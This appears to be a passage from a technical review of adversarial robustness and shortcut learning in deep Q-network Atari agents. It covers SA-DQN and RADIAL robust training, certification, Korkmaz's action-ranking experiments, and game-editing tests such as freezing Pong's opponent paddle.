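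| | The pattern predicts reward in ordinary frames | The pattern exploits an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes the estimate of the ball's height** | A faint trace that normally accompanies a lower ball | Interference from unrelated features shifts the reading |
| **Bypasses the estimate** | A trace that normally accompanies frames where "down" pays, whatever the ball's height | Random weights on black pixels raise the value of "down" |

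To tell the routes apart, an experimenter first needs to find the network's estimate of the ball's height. A linear probe fits a weighted sum of a layer's units to the true height, which the console's memory provides. Stevinson and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered the state of a board game from a network's activity. If a perturbation changes the probe's reading, and the new action suits a ball at the height the probe now gives, the first route is plausible. If the action changes but the reading does not, the perturbation has bypassed the estimate.

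A change in the network's estimate of a feature is not enough to show that this change flipped the action. Suppose the Q-value of "up" minus that of "down" is $2h + r$, where $h$ is the estimated height of the ball above the paddle and $r$ is the contribution of everything else. In the clean frame $h$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 0, so "up" leads by 0.2. A perturbation lowers $h$ to 0.05 and $r$ to −0.25, so "down" leads by 0.15. Restoring only $h$ still leaves "down" ahead by 0.05, while restoring only $r$ puts "up" ahead by 0.1. The flip therefore came from the change in $r$, which bypasses the height estimate.

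The same swap is possible in a real DQN. The experimenter runs the network on the clean and perturbed frames, then replaces only the component of the perturbed activity along the probe's direction with its clean value. If the greedy action returns to normal, the change in the estimate was necessary for the flip. Setting only that component of the clean activity to its perturbed value tests whether the change was sufficient. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the experimenter should first check that shifting clean activity along the probe's direction changes the action as moving the real ball does.

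The attack studies described so far did not make this measurement, so it is still unclear which route invisible perturbations take in DQNs. One result provides some evidence for the bypass. Tekgul and Asokan's masks usually pushed independently trained Pong DQNs towards different actions, but the networks should have agreed more often if they had all misread the ball's position in the same way. Interference could also explain the low agreement, since networks that pack their features differently could misjudge the ball in different directions.

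## Training Q-networks to ignore small perturbations

Robust training, also called adversarial training, penalises a Q-network when a small perturbation could change its greedy action. It is meant to produce agents that withstand attacks, but it can also test what Q-values depend on. If an ordinary DQN needs fragile patterns to play well, a network that can't use them should score lower on clean frames. The score should drop little if the fragility comes from approximation errors instead. However, a high clean score would not prove that approximation errors are the cause, because fragile patterns might help an ordinary DQN even in games where the ball and paddles alone are enough to win.

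### The penalty in SA-DQN

The simplest approach is to attack the agent while it learns and store the perturbed frames in its memory. Behzadan and Munir tried this on several Atari games, and Zhang and colleagues tested an agent trained with attacks on half of the frames. Without attacks, that agent scored 10.1 in Pong, compared with 21 for an ordinary DQN, and it still lost every point under attack.

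Zhang and colleagues' own method, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), trains on clean frames and adds a penalty $R(\theta)$ to the Q-learning loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_H\big(y - Q_\theta(s,a)\big) + R(\theta)$$

$$R(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; \max_{b \neq a^*} \big[ Q_\theta(\hat{s}, b) - Q_\theta(\hat{s}, a^*) \big], \; -c \Big\}$$

Here $L_H$ is the Huber loss, which squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size, and $y$ is the usual Q-learning target. The penalty works as follows:

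- $a^*$ is the greedy action in the clean frame $s$, according to the network itself. Nobody tells the network whether that action is a good one.
- The square brackets hold the lead of a rival action $b$ over $a^*$ in a perturbed frame $\hat{s}$. The lead is negative as long as $a^*$ stays on top.
- The two inner maximums pick the strongest rival and the worst perturbation within the permitted set $B(s)$.
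- The floor $-c$, where $c$ is a small positive constant, stops the penalty from falling further once $a^*$ leads every rival by at least $c$ under every permitted perturbation.
- The sum runs over the frames in the training batch.

If a frame has Seaquest's average action gap of 0.04 and the worst perturbation reduces the gap by 0.10, another action's Q-value ends up 0.06 above that of the original best action. This 0.06 is the frame's penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by making the network less sensitive to pixel changes, which is the intended effect, or by widening the gap in the clean frame.

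The second route can make the Q-values wrong. If $c$ is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.04, even a network that doesn't respond to the perturbation can lower its loss by overstating the gap. The problem is clearer in Pong, where redundant actions have equal true values but the penalty is lowest when the network puts one of them ahead of the others by $c$.

Finding the worst perturbation exactly is too slow, so Zhang and colleagues offer two approximations. Projected gradient descent searches for a harmful perturbation but may miss the worst one. Convex relaxation computes an upper limit on the damage that any permitted perturbation could do, so a network with a low limit is safe from all of them.

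### Later methods

RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, also uses bounds on the Q-values. It gets them by interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and upper bound on each unit's value. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$, the bounds are $w \cdot x$ plus or minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, and each later layer's bounds follow from those of the layer before. These bounds can be much too wide. If one unit computes $x$ and another $-x$, their sum is always zero, but adding their separate ranges allows anything from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$.

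In the form that Korkmaz gives in her 2026 supplement, RADIAL's penalty for a frame is

$$\sum_b \max\big(0, Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,b)\big) \cdot \max\big(0, \overline{Q}(s,b) - \underline{Q}(s,a^*) + \eta\big)$$

where $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are the upper and lower limits and $\eta$ is a margin. The second factor measures how far the rival's range overlaps the greedy action's range, and the first measures how much worse the rival is.

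Suppose the greedy action has a Q-value of 1.0 and a lower limit of 0.9, and η is zero. Another action with a Q-value of 0.6 and an upper limit of 1.0 adds 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04, to the loss. A near-duplicate of the greedy action with a Q-value of 0.99 and an upper limit of 1.09 adds only 0.01 × 0.19, or about 0.002, although a perturbation could more easily make the agent choose it. RADIAL therefore penalizes redundant actions only lightly, unlike SA-DQN.

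WocaR, from Liang and colleagues in 2022, estimates the value the agent would get under the worst attack and combines it with the ordinary Q-learning target. According to Li and colleagues, it trains more efficiently than earlier methods. Their 2024 method reduces the largest Bellman error over all permitted perturbations of a frame. It aims for Q-values that are accurate on both clean and perturbed frames, with no separate penalty on the ranking of actions. In 2025, Li and colleagues extended the approach to Proximal Policy Optimization.

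### Scores with and without an attack

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of training in 2020. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes. The attacks change each pixel by at most one grey level (1/255) and use ten steps of projected gradient descent, except for imitation learning, where they use only four and are therefore weaker.

| Training | Freeway, clean | Freeway, attacked | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, attacked |
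|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 34.0 | 0.0 | 1,308 | 56 |
| Attacks on half of the training frames | 25.4 | 0.0 | 1,126 | 9 |
| Robust imitation learning | 32.9 | 32.5 | 239 | 191 |
| SA-DQN (gradient descent) | 33.9 | 23.7 | 1,245 | 1,006 |

SA-DQN lost almost none of its score on clean frames in Freeway and about 5% in BankHeist, and it kept most of its score under attack in both games. In Pong, it won every point with and without the attack.

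RoadRunner was harder for SA-DQN, which scored 34,032 on clean frames and 20,402 under attack. The 2024 agent of Li and colleagues scored much higher in both conditions and lost less than 3% of its clean score at the same epsilon. The two teams trained their agents separately, so part of the difference between the 2020 and 2024 results may have causes other than the robustness method.

These attacks push the agent away from its greedy action in each frame without planning ahead, whereas PA-AD does plan ahead. A robust agent's worst-case score could therefore be lower than the scores in the table.

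The small clean-score losses are evidence that a DQN doesn't need fragile patterns to play Atari well. An ordinary DQN may still use such patterns, even if both agents had enough information without them. Pong is particularly uninformative because an agent that has lost some useful information can still reach the maximum score of 21.

### What a certificate guarantees

An agent's score under attack depends on the attacker's skill. A certificate does not, because it is a proof that no perturbation within epsilon changes the greedy action in a given frame. Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate, the share of an agent's actions during play that have such a proof.

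The SA-DQN trained with gradient descent won every point in Pong under attack, but none of its actions could be certified. The bounds on its Q-values may have been too loose for a proof, or harmful perturbations may have existed that the attack did not find. SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation is better suited to certification because training directly lowers the bounds that the proof uses. Its scores did not fall further when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with 50 steps of gradient descent.

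If every frame of a game has a certificate, the attacker also can't change the score. The first action stays the same, so the second frame is the same as in a clean game, and the same reasoning applies to every frame that follows. This argument fails if even one frame lacks a certificate, because a changed action there can lead to frames that the clean game never reached. If 99% of frames have certificates, a game of 1,000 decisions has about ten without one, which may be enough for an attacker. Qu and colleagues needed to perturb only about six frames in Breakout, though they made large changes to single pixels.

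Another approach builds the limit into the network. Li and colleagues describe a 2023 design by Nie and colleagues that caps how fast the outputs can change anywhere in the input space. The cap certifies every frame with a large enough action gap, without searching for attacks during training. Frames with small gaps remain uncertified, no matter how the network arrives at its Q-values.

In 2026, certification still covers individual frames and a stated size and type of perturbation. Korkmaz's paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) tests SA-DQN, RADIAL and the 2024 method of Li and colleagues as the state of the art. Her supplement claims that the promises of certified safety do not hold. But her experiments force agents to take particular actions instead of perturbing frames, so they don't contradict any certificate. They challenge the assumption that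 a certified network's Q-values are otherwise sound.

### Directions that still work on robust agents

Korkmaz also tested robust agents in her 2022 study of high-sensitivity directions. She computed the directions on ordinary double DQNs and added them to every frame that an SA-DQN agent received. The table shows the impact.

| Game | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
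|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Perturbations along directions from the same game lowered the robust agents' scores by between 40% and 100% of their range, while noise of the same length had almost no effect. Korkmaz concludes that robust and ordinary agents share the same non-robust features.

The sizes of the perturbations complicate this, because she set the length of each direction by the random-noise control, not by the epsilon used in robust training. Changing all 28,224 inputs by one grey step gives the same Euclidean length as changing 100 inputs by about 17 grey steps, and 17 steps is far outside the range that SA-DQN trains for. The agent may therefore have kept its protection within that range and failed beyond it.

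Korkmaz's 2024 maps seem to support the opposite conclusion. The most sensitive areas of SA-DQN agents were much more tightly concentrated than those of ordinary agents and lay in different parts of the screen. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the robust agents' sensitivity also varied much more from frame to frame.

The linear model may explain the concentration. In it, the worst perturbation changes the action gap in proportion to the sum of the absolute weight differences. Penalizing that change favours a network with a few strong responses over one with thousands of weak ones, because the weak ones add up. Concentration would also explain the more even frequency spectrum of the robust agents' maps, which Korkmaz reports as a separate signature, since any pattern confined to a few pixels spreads widely over the frequencies.

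A concentrated response could be to the ball or a paddle, which the agent should respond to, rather than to a non-robust feature. The maps show where the sensitivity is but don't connect it to objects in the game.

The spikes over time may come from the penalty's floor. The gradient of the cost is small in frames where training has given the greedy action a comfortable lead, so the few frames where it has failed to do so stand out. Korkmaz plots standardised gradients, which show how uneven an agent's sensitivity is but don't show that a robust agent is more sensitive overall.

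The transfer result and the maps can both be right. Suppose an ordinary agent's average squared gradient is 9 at pixel A and 0 at pixel B, while a robust agent's is 1 at A and 4 at B. If the gradients at the two pixels vary independently, the first map contains only A and the second only B. But a change at A still moves the robust agent's loss half as far as an equal change at B. A perturbation can do harm if it overlaps only partly with an agent's gradients, while the map shows only the single pattern that overlaps with them most. The perturbations in the transfer test may also have been large enough to take the network beyond the region that its gradients describe.

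Korkmaz made a stronger claim in 2022, that ordinary and robust agents share "the exact same" directions. That doesn't fit maps that cover different areas. The feature correlation quotient, with the robust agent's run as the reference, could measure how much the two agents' maps overlap. In the two-pixel example, the quotient is 1/4.

### Brightness, blur, rotation and compression

Agents trained to be robust could also fail under changes that no attacker designed. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) applied the same image transformation to every frame, without using the network's weights. The transformations included increased brightness or contrast, median blur, JPEG-style compression and small rotations. The table gives the impact values for ordinary double DQNs, SA-DQN agents and RADIAL agents.

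| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of these values are too close to 1 to separate the agents. Korkmaz used settings that had already ruined ordinary agents in an earlier test, so a robust agent could hardly do worse. Blur is the exception, and its results favour robust training. SA-DQN lost almost nothing to blur in BankHeist, where the ordinary agent collapsed, and both robust agents did slightly better than the ordinary one in Pong. The Pong result may be weak evidence about features, because a three-by-three median filter would erase a ball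 of about two pixels if it ran on the shrunken frames.

Korkmaz made a more useful comparison by varying the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. The ordinary agents held up better than the robust ones over a wide range of settings. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness barely affected the ordinary agent, but the robust agent lost nearly its entire score range. If these numbers are grey levels, as seems likely from their size, the robust agent failed at about three times the perturbation size that SA-DQN trains for.

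She explains this by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine, high-frequency detail, so robust training would protect the agent in that band and leave it more exposed in others. But the permitted set in SA-DQN includes every pattern that changes each pixel by at most one grey step, even a uniform brightening, so robust training also protects against faint low-frequency changes. Its protection may end beyond that size, but this does not explain why an ordinary agent, with no protection, copes better.

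Cancellation may be the cause. In an ordinary network, thousands of small weight differences with mixed signs mostly cancel when every pixel brightens by the same amount. Less cancellation happens in a robust network with a few strong responses. Summing the signed gradients for both kinds of agent would test this.

A person could easily play Pong on a slightly brighter screen, so an agent that fails there must depend on more than the positions of the ball and paddles. Sun and colleagues object that such frames lie outside the training distribution, but that is equally true for both kinds of agent, so it does not explain the difference between them.

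### A theorem about the penalty

Korkmaz's ICLR paper proves that robust training can protect the greedy action while damaging the other Q-values in a small decision process with two states, three actions and a linear Q-function. Every action leads from one state to the other. The best action is action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2, and action 3 is second-best in both.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the true values in state 1 could be those in the first row below. The second row shows these values after raising the weights of actions 1 and 2 by 1.5% and lowering those of action 3 by 1.5%.

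| Q-values in state 1 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.000 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| Altered | 1.015 | 0.497 | 0.493 |

The altered values overestimate the best action and swap the order of the other two. For perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.05, the change lowers the penalty by about 0.033 over the two states, while the mean squared Q-learning error rises from zero to about 0.0002. The total loss is therefore lower for the wrong values than for the true ones.

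Any sufficiently small change of this kind lowers the loss, because the penalty falls in proportion to the change while the squared error grows with its square. The order of the actions changes because the penalty depends only on the highest-valued competing action. Lowering that action's value reduces the loss until another action overtakes it.

The penalty in the proof lacks SA-DQN's floor of $-c$. In the example, the greedy action leads its strongest rival by at least 0.43 under every permitted perturbation. If $c$ were 0.4, the true values would already reach the floor, and no change to them could lower the loss. Changing them can still lower the loss wherever the lead under the worst perturbation is smaller than $c$, which could include most frames when action gaps are as small as Seaquest's. SA-DQN therefore limits the effect the theorem describes but does not remove it.

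### Forcing the second-best or the worst action

Korkmaz tests trained agents by making them take the action that their own Q-values rank second or last in a randomly chosen share of frames. The agents play greedily in the remaining frames. She measures the lost score as a fraction of the possible loss and repeats the test for every share of frames from 0 to 1. The area under the resulting curve is the average loss. If the Q-values rank the actions correctly, taking the second-ranked action should reduce the score less than taking the last-ranked one.

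| Game | Agent | Second-ranked action | Last-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 0.191 | 0.398 |
| BankHeist | Robust | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 0.247 | 0.393 |
| RoadRunner | Robust | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Ordinary | 0.302 | 0.311 |
| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 | 0.241 |

The ordinary agents ranked the two actions correctly in BankHeist and RoadRunner, and the difference in Freeway is too small to tell. For the robust agents, taking the action they ranked worst hurt performance less than taking the one they ranked second-best in all three games. The ranking must have changed, because a general difference in how well the agents recover from mistakes would move both numbers in the same direction.

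Q-values estimate how much one wrong action lowers the return if the agent plays greedily afterward, so they needn't predict what happens when the experimenter overrides the agent's actions in half of the frames. But Korkmaz plots a case where the last-ranked action hurts performance less than the second-ranked one at every share of overridden frames, including small shares, where the estimate should apply best.

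She concludes that robust training leaves the unchosen actions with random values. But random values would make the two costs about equal on average, and here the order is reversed. The cause could be the pressure described in the theorem, which acts on the strongest competing action and so usually on the best alternative.

Redundant actions may also contribute. When two actions do the same thing, an ordinary agent ranks the duplicate second and loses no reward when forced to take it. SA-DQN's penalty is lower when the duplicate's Q-value drops below the best action's, so a less useful action can rank second. The results for the second-ranked action fit this explanation, since the robust and ordinary agents differ most in BankHeist and least in Freeway, which has few redundant actions.

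Korkmaz found the same pattern for RADIAL and for the 2024 method of Li and colleagues. Agents trained with any of the three methods also had higher Q-values for the greedy action than ordinary agents, although their scores were similar. The result is most surprising for Li and colleagues' method, which aims at accurate values and has no penalty on the ranking.

The lost information could also have come from fragile patterns. If an ordinary DQN uses faint but predictive details to rank its less attractive actions, robust training would remove those details and the ranking with them. Training a DQN with SA-DQN's penalty at an epsilon of zero would separate the two explanations, because the penalty would then only widen the action gap to $c$ and would not discourage the use of fragile patterns. If the ranking still reversed, widening the gap would be the cause.

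### The case for robust training

Zhang and colleagues designed SA-DQN to keep the top-ranked action unchanged, and it succeeds at that. A DQN uses only the greedy action when it plays, so an agent can play well with poor value estimates for the other actions. Korkmaz herself reports similar scores for robust and ordinary agents. Zhang and colleagues also found that a robust objective can improve performance without perturbations. Their version of Proximal Policy Optimization raised the average reward of a simulated walking humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624, though that agent receives body measurements instead of pixels.

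Li and colleagues agree that earlier methods lost clean performance by forcing the network to be smooth, but they argue that this loss is unnecessary because, under their consistency assumption, the true Q-values already give a robust policy. Their 2024 paper predates Korkmaz's experiments and doesn't address them. Her results don't contradict their theorem, which concerns exact Q-values, but they are evidence against the claim that the training method closely approximates those values for actions the agent doesn't choose.

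The Q-values of unchosen actions matter even if resistance to attack is the only concern. Attacks that push an agent towards its worst action, such as that of Pattanaik and colleagues, use the agent's own Q-values to identify that action. A robust agent's Q-values would lead them to an action that isn't the most harmful, and the agent would look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in continuous control, where an attack fails if the Q-function behind it is inaccurate. They therefore learned a separate Q-function for the finished policy and used it for the attack.

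Choosing actions with a separate network could also protect the Q-values. The robust imitation learning in the comparison above, by Fischer and colleagues, uses one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions. It applies robust training only to the second, so this training doesn't push the Q-network to distort its ranking of actions. In BankHeist, the agent's clean score was only 239, against 1,308 for the ordinary DQN, but it kept about 80% of that 239 under the four-step attack.

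## Experiments that change the game itself

An observation perturbation changes the agent's input but not the game's state, so an agent that fails under one may still have been using the right variables. To find out which variables matter to an agent, an experimenter can move, recolour or freeze an object in the game, let the game render the new frame, and see how the agent responds. An agent that plays Pong by tracking the ball should react when the ball is moved and play as before when the opponent's paddle is frozen.

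### How to change one thing at a time

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) edits the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells. The game overwrites any edit to one of them at the next step, so only an edit to the other moves the paddle. Other groups have written their own copies of the games, in which every object has adjustable settings.

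A lower score after a change to the game is hard to interpret on its own, because the new game may be harder or require different play. Experimenters therefore compare the agent with people who play both versions, or with an agent trained on the changed version.

An experiment that changes the game should alter only what the experimenter wants to test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls a change that affects only the pixels, such as adversarial noise, a distortion. A semantics-preserving change alters the game's state but keeps the relation of interest, such as mirroring a Breakout screen so that the hole in the brick wall appears on the other side. A "fat-hand" change alters more than the experimenter intended. For instance, teleporting the player changes its distance to every enemy at once, so the experimenter can't tell which distance mattered.

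### Small changes in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of line segments and earns points for each segment it crosses for the first time, while five enemies patrol the grid. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an adjustable copy of the game and trained a double DQN with dueling layers and prioritized replay on it. Korkmaz's agents used the same additions, so the results are directly relevant to the networks she attacked.

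The game always started in the same way during training. Witty and colleagues then made one change before play began, each time producing a state that the agent could not have met in training. To check that the changed games were playable, they trained a separate agent on each kind of change. The right-hand column gives that agent's score as a share of the baseline.

| Change | Agent trained on the change |
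|---|---|
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player in a random free place, away from enemies | 90% |
| Add one segment to the grid | 94% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The ordinary agent did worst when the player started in a new place or when some segments were already filled. It mostly stood still and often died without crossing a single segment. In one example, filling a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though the change brought the player closer to finishing the level. Specially trained agents did well in both situations, so the difficulty of these situations doesn't explain the ordinary agent's failure. When enemies were removed, even the specially trained agent did badly, so the comparison can't rule out difficulty in that case.

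Witty and colleagues also compared the network's estimate of each state's value with the reward that followed. In the ordinary game the errors were small and could be positive or negative. In changed states the network always overestimated, and the overestimates were largest where the agent played worst. Part of this follows from the definition of a Q-value, which assumes that the agent will keep playing well. If the agent stands still, the real return drops, and an unchanged estimate becomes too high. The overestimates therefore show that the Q-values don't reflect the collapse in play, but not which part of the picture caused it.

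The filled segments are a causal game variable, since a segment that is already full earns nothing. But in a game that always starts the same way, they also show how far the player has come along its usual route. An agent that had memorised a route could use them to track its progress, and would have no next move if they were filled out of order. One result fits this explanation. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, which breaks up any fixed route, the agent's reward in the changed states almost doubled. Training for longer on the fixed start made the agent slightly worse in those states.

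### Checking what a saliency map suggests

Saliency maps, such as gradient maps, show which parts of the input an agent is sensitive to, and researchers often treat them as explanations of the agent's behavior. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 such explanations from 11 papers and found that only three came with more direct experimental evidence. They then tested some explanations of this kind on an agent with the same convolutional layers as a standard DQN. They trained the agent with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a close relative of A3C that learns action probabilities instead of Q-values.

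In Amidar, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The displayed score doesn't affect the enemies or the grid, but it rises as the player advances, so an agent could use it to track its progress along a route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random values every few steps, fixing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died earlier, and the two that put the numbers out of order clearly degraded its play.

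The agent had therefore come to depend on the score, which is large, bright and legible but has no effect on the game. The saliency map didn't show how much reward each change would cause the agent to lose, since the score remained about equally salient throughout. The correlation between lost reward and change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

Atrey and colleagues' other two tests examined the saliency maps more than the agents' play. A well-known account of Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it, and the map marked the tunnel. The marking faded when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to match did not restore the original pattern. In Amidar, the maps seemed to mark enemies more strongly when they were close to the player, but moving an enemy closer had almost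 no effect on its saliency.

The experiment with the displayed score does not prove that DQNs use the score too, because the agent was not a DQN. A DQN learns from the same pictures and could find the same regularity, and Witty and colleagues' agent failed in the same game in a way consistent with this. The warning about importance maps applies to DQNs more readily, since it concerns how people read the maps. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found that importance maps for both PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The maps did not show that the agents would fail to return the ball once the opponent was out of sight.

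### Why the opponent's paddle predicts the ball

The game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height tracks the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights in every tenth frame while a random agent played 100,000 frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

At that correlation, a linear prediction of the ball's height from the opponent's paddle leaves only 0.8% of the variance unexplained. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels of vertical play, the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that lined it up with the opponent's paddle would usually reach the ball. The correlation might be lower in the faster rallies of a trained agent, but those rallies start with the opponent's paddle at the ball's height, because it has just hit the ball.

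Suppose that the difference between the Q-values of "up" and "down", while the ball is approaching, is

$$G = k \left[ w\,b + (1 - w)\,e - a \right]$$

Here $b$ is the height of the ball, $e$ the height of the opponent's paddle, $a$ the height of the agent's paddle, and $k$ a positive scale. The weight $w$ is the share that the ball contributes. The agent follows the ball at $w = 1$ and the opponent at $w = 0$.

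In training, $b$ and $e$ are nearly equal, so every value of $w$ gives nearly the same $G$, and the Q-learning target hardly distinguishes between these values. A network with $w = 0$ predicts accurately on its training frames, so nobody could detect the problem from the training error alone. The value of $w$ the network learns depends on which object is easier to read, and the flickering ball is harder to read than the paddle.

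The two solutions give different results when the experimenter freezes the opponent's paddle after it has returned the ball. The ball continues on the same path, so "up" is as good as before. If anything, the agent's prospects improve, because the opponent has to start its next move from the wrong place. But $e$ now keeps its old value, and $G$ changes unless $w = 1$. The paddle's height predicts where the ball will arrive without influencing it, so an estimate based on the paddle is accurate in training but not causal.

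By this formula, an agent can miss the ball even when half of its estimate comes from the ball. Suppose the ball drifts 60 pixels up or down as it crosses the screen. An agent with $w = 0.9$ ends up 6 pixels off, which its paddle can cover, but an agent with $w = 0.5$ ends up 30 pixels off and misses by a wide margin. A collapse in the frozen version therefore shows that the agent depends heavily on the opponent, but not that it ignores the ball.

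### Freezing the opponent

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on several kinds of agent, including a standard DQN. The edit reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. Each score below is the average of the middle half of game scores, which reduces the influence of outliers.

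| Agent | What it learns | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q-values | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | Q-values, several update steps at once | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | Q-values, with an entropy term in the reward | 20 | −16 |
| C51 | A distribution of returns per action | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | Action probabilities | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | Action probabilities, trained on many machines | 9 | 6 |

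The DQN went from winning almost every rally to losing by roughly 21 to 6, which is only slightly better than random play. All the value-based agents failed in the same way, so the shortcut carries over to DQNs in Pong. Freezing the paddle is a cleaner test than hiding it because every frame still contains all the usual objects, though in unusual positions.

A separate experiment shows that the frozen version of Pong is not too hard to learn. In HackAtari, Delfosse and colleagues found that a PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent froze, but a PPO agent trained on the frozen version scored 18.1. The study's human players are a poor control for Pong because they were already losing the ordinary game (−13.7) and did about as badly in the frozen one (−12.2).

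An agent can also win ordinary Pong without observing the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects that their decision-tree agents receive, the agents learned to play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent could hardly reach. In another run, the researchers kept the opponent in the list but added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and those agents did not rely on the opponent either. All of these agents used PPO and never had to find the ball among pixels, so a DQN might have more trouble. Still, the experiment shows that a policy based on the ball can do well in ordinary Pong, although ordinary training does not favor it.

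IMPALA's score barely dropped. Blüml and colleagues suggest several causes, including its data collection and smoother updates, and argue that network design matters more than the learning algorithm. This is hard to judge because the paper describes the networks inconsistently. According to the main text, every agent except IMPALA used the standard DQN layers, but according to the appendix, PPO also used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network can't be the whole explanation, because PPO fell to −15. IMPALA also started from a much lower score.

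### Simplified versions of other games

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations were intended to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They argue that if people cope with a simpler version and an agent doesn't, the agent must have learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The table shows some of the DQN's scores.

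| Game | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | All bricks red | 123 | 144 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 123 | 4 |
| Boxing | Player red | 92 | −2 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by one pixel | 4,173 | 1,314 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 | 475 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 |
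| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stay still | 59,269 | 235,031 |

Roughly 130 people each learned one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and one variation for another 15. Their scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 games and lower in two, slightly in BankHeist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. This is good evidence that most of the changes are harmless to people, but the comparison with agents favours people. They always played the variation last, after the most practice, and they could adapt while they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed.

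A drop in the DQN's score can mean something different in Kangaroo than in Pong. In Kangaroo, the agent is supposed to climb to its joey, but punching monkeys earns more points in total, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys removes that source of reward. The monkeys were not a proxy for something else, and an accurate estimate of the original game's rewards would have favoured punching them. Even the PPO agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the version without monkeys scored 0 in HackAtari, so finding the way up is also an exploration problem.

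The Breakout results suggest that the problem is how the DQN detects the ball. The network receives greyscale images, so recolouring an object only changes its brightness. Turning the bricks red made no difference, but turning the paddle and ball red ruined the agent's play. This is compatible with a network that follows the ball, as it should, but recognises it by its usual brightness. The same could be true of the red boxer.

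The Space Invaders result is harder to explain. Shields block missiles, so their position is a causal variable, but shifting them by one pixel on a 160-pixel-wide screen should rarely change the best action. The DQN still lost more than two-thirds of its score, although the margin of error is large and the PPO agent was unaffected. Perhaps the DQN uses the edges of the shields as landmarks for its own position, or perhaps its Q-values are tied to the exact frames of the original game. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

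Blüml and colleagues have shown that DQNs often fail to transfer their play to a simpler version of a game. To conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts in every such case, we would also need to identify the feature each agent uses as a proxy, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent's paddle. A DQN can also do better in a changed game, as happened in Star Gunner.

### A shortcut can be robust, and a causal variable fragile

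When the Pong agent fails against a frozen opponent, its network may read every object on the screen correctly but base its action on the wrong one. Under an invisible perturbation, the network may misread the right object, or the perturbation may change the action without affecting how the network reads the objects. An attacker has to search for a harmful perturbation, since random noise of the same size does almost nothing. In Amidar, however, Witty and colleagues changed the game at random, and this was enough to make the agent stand still.

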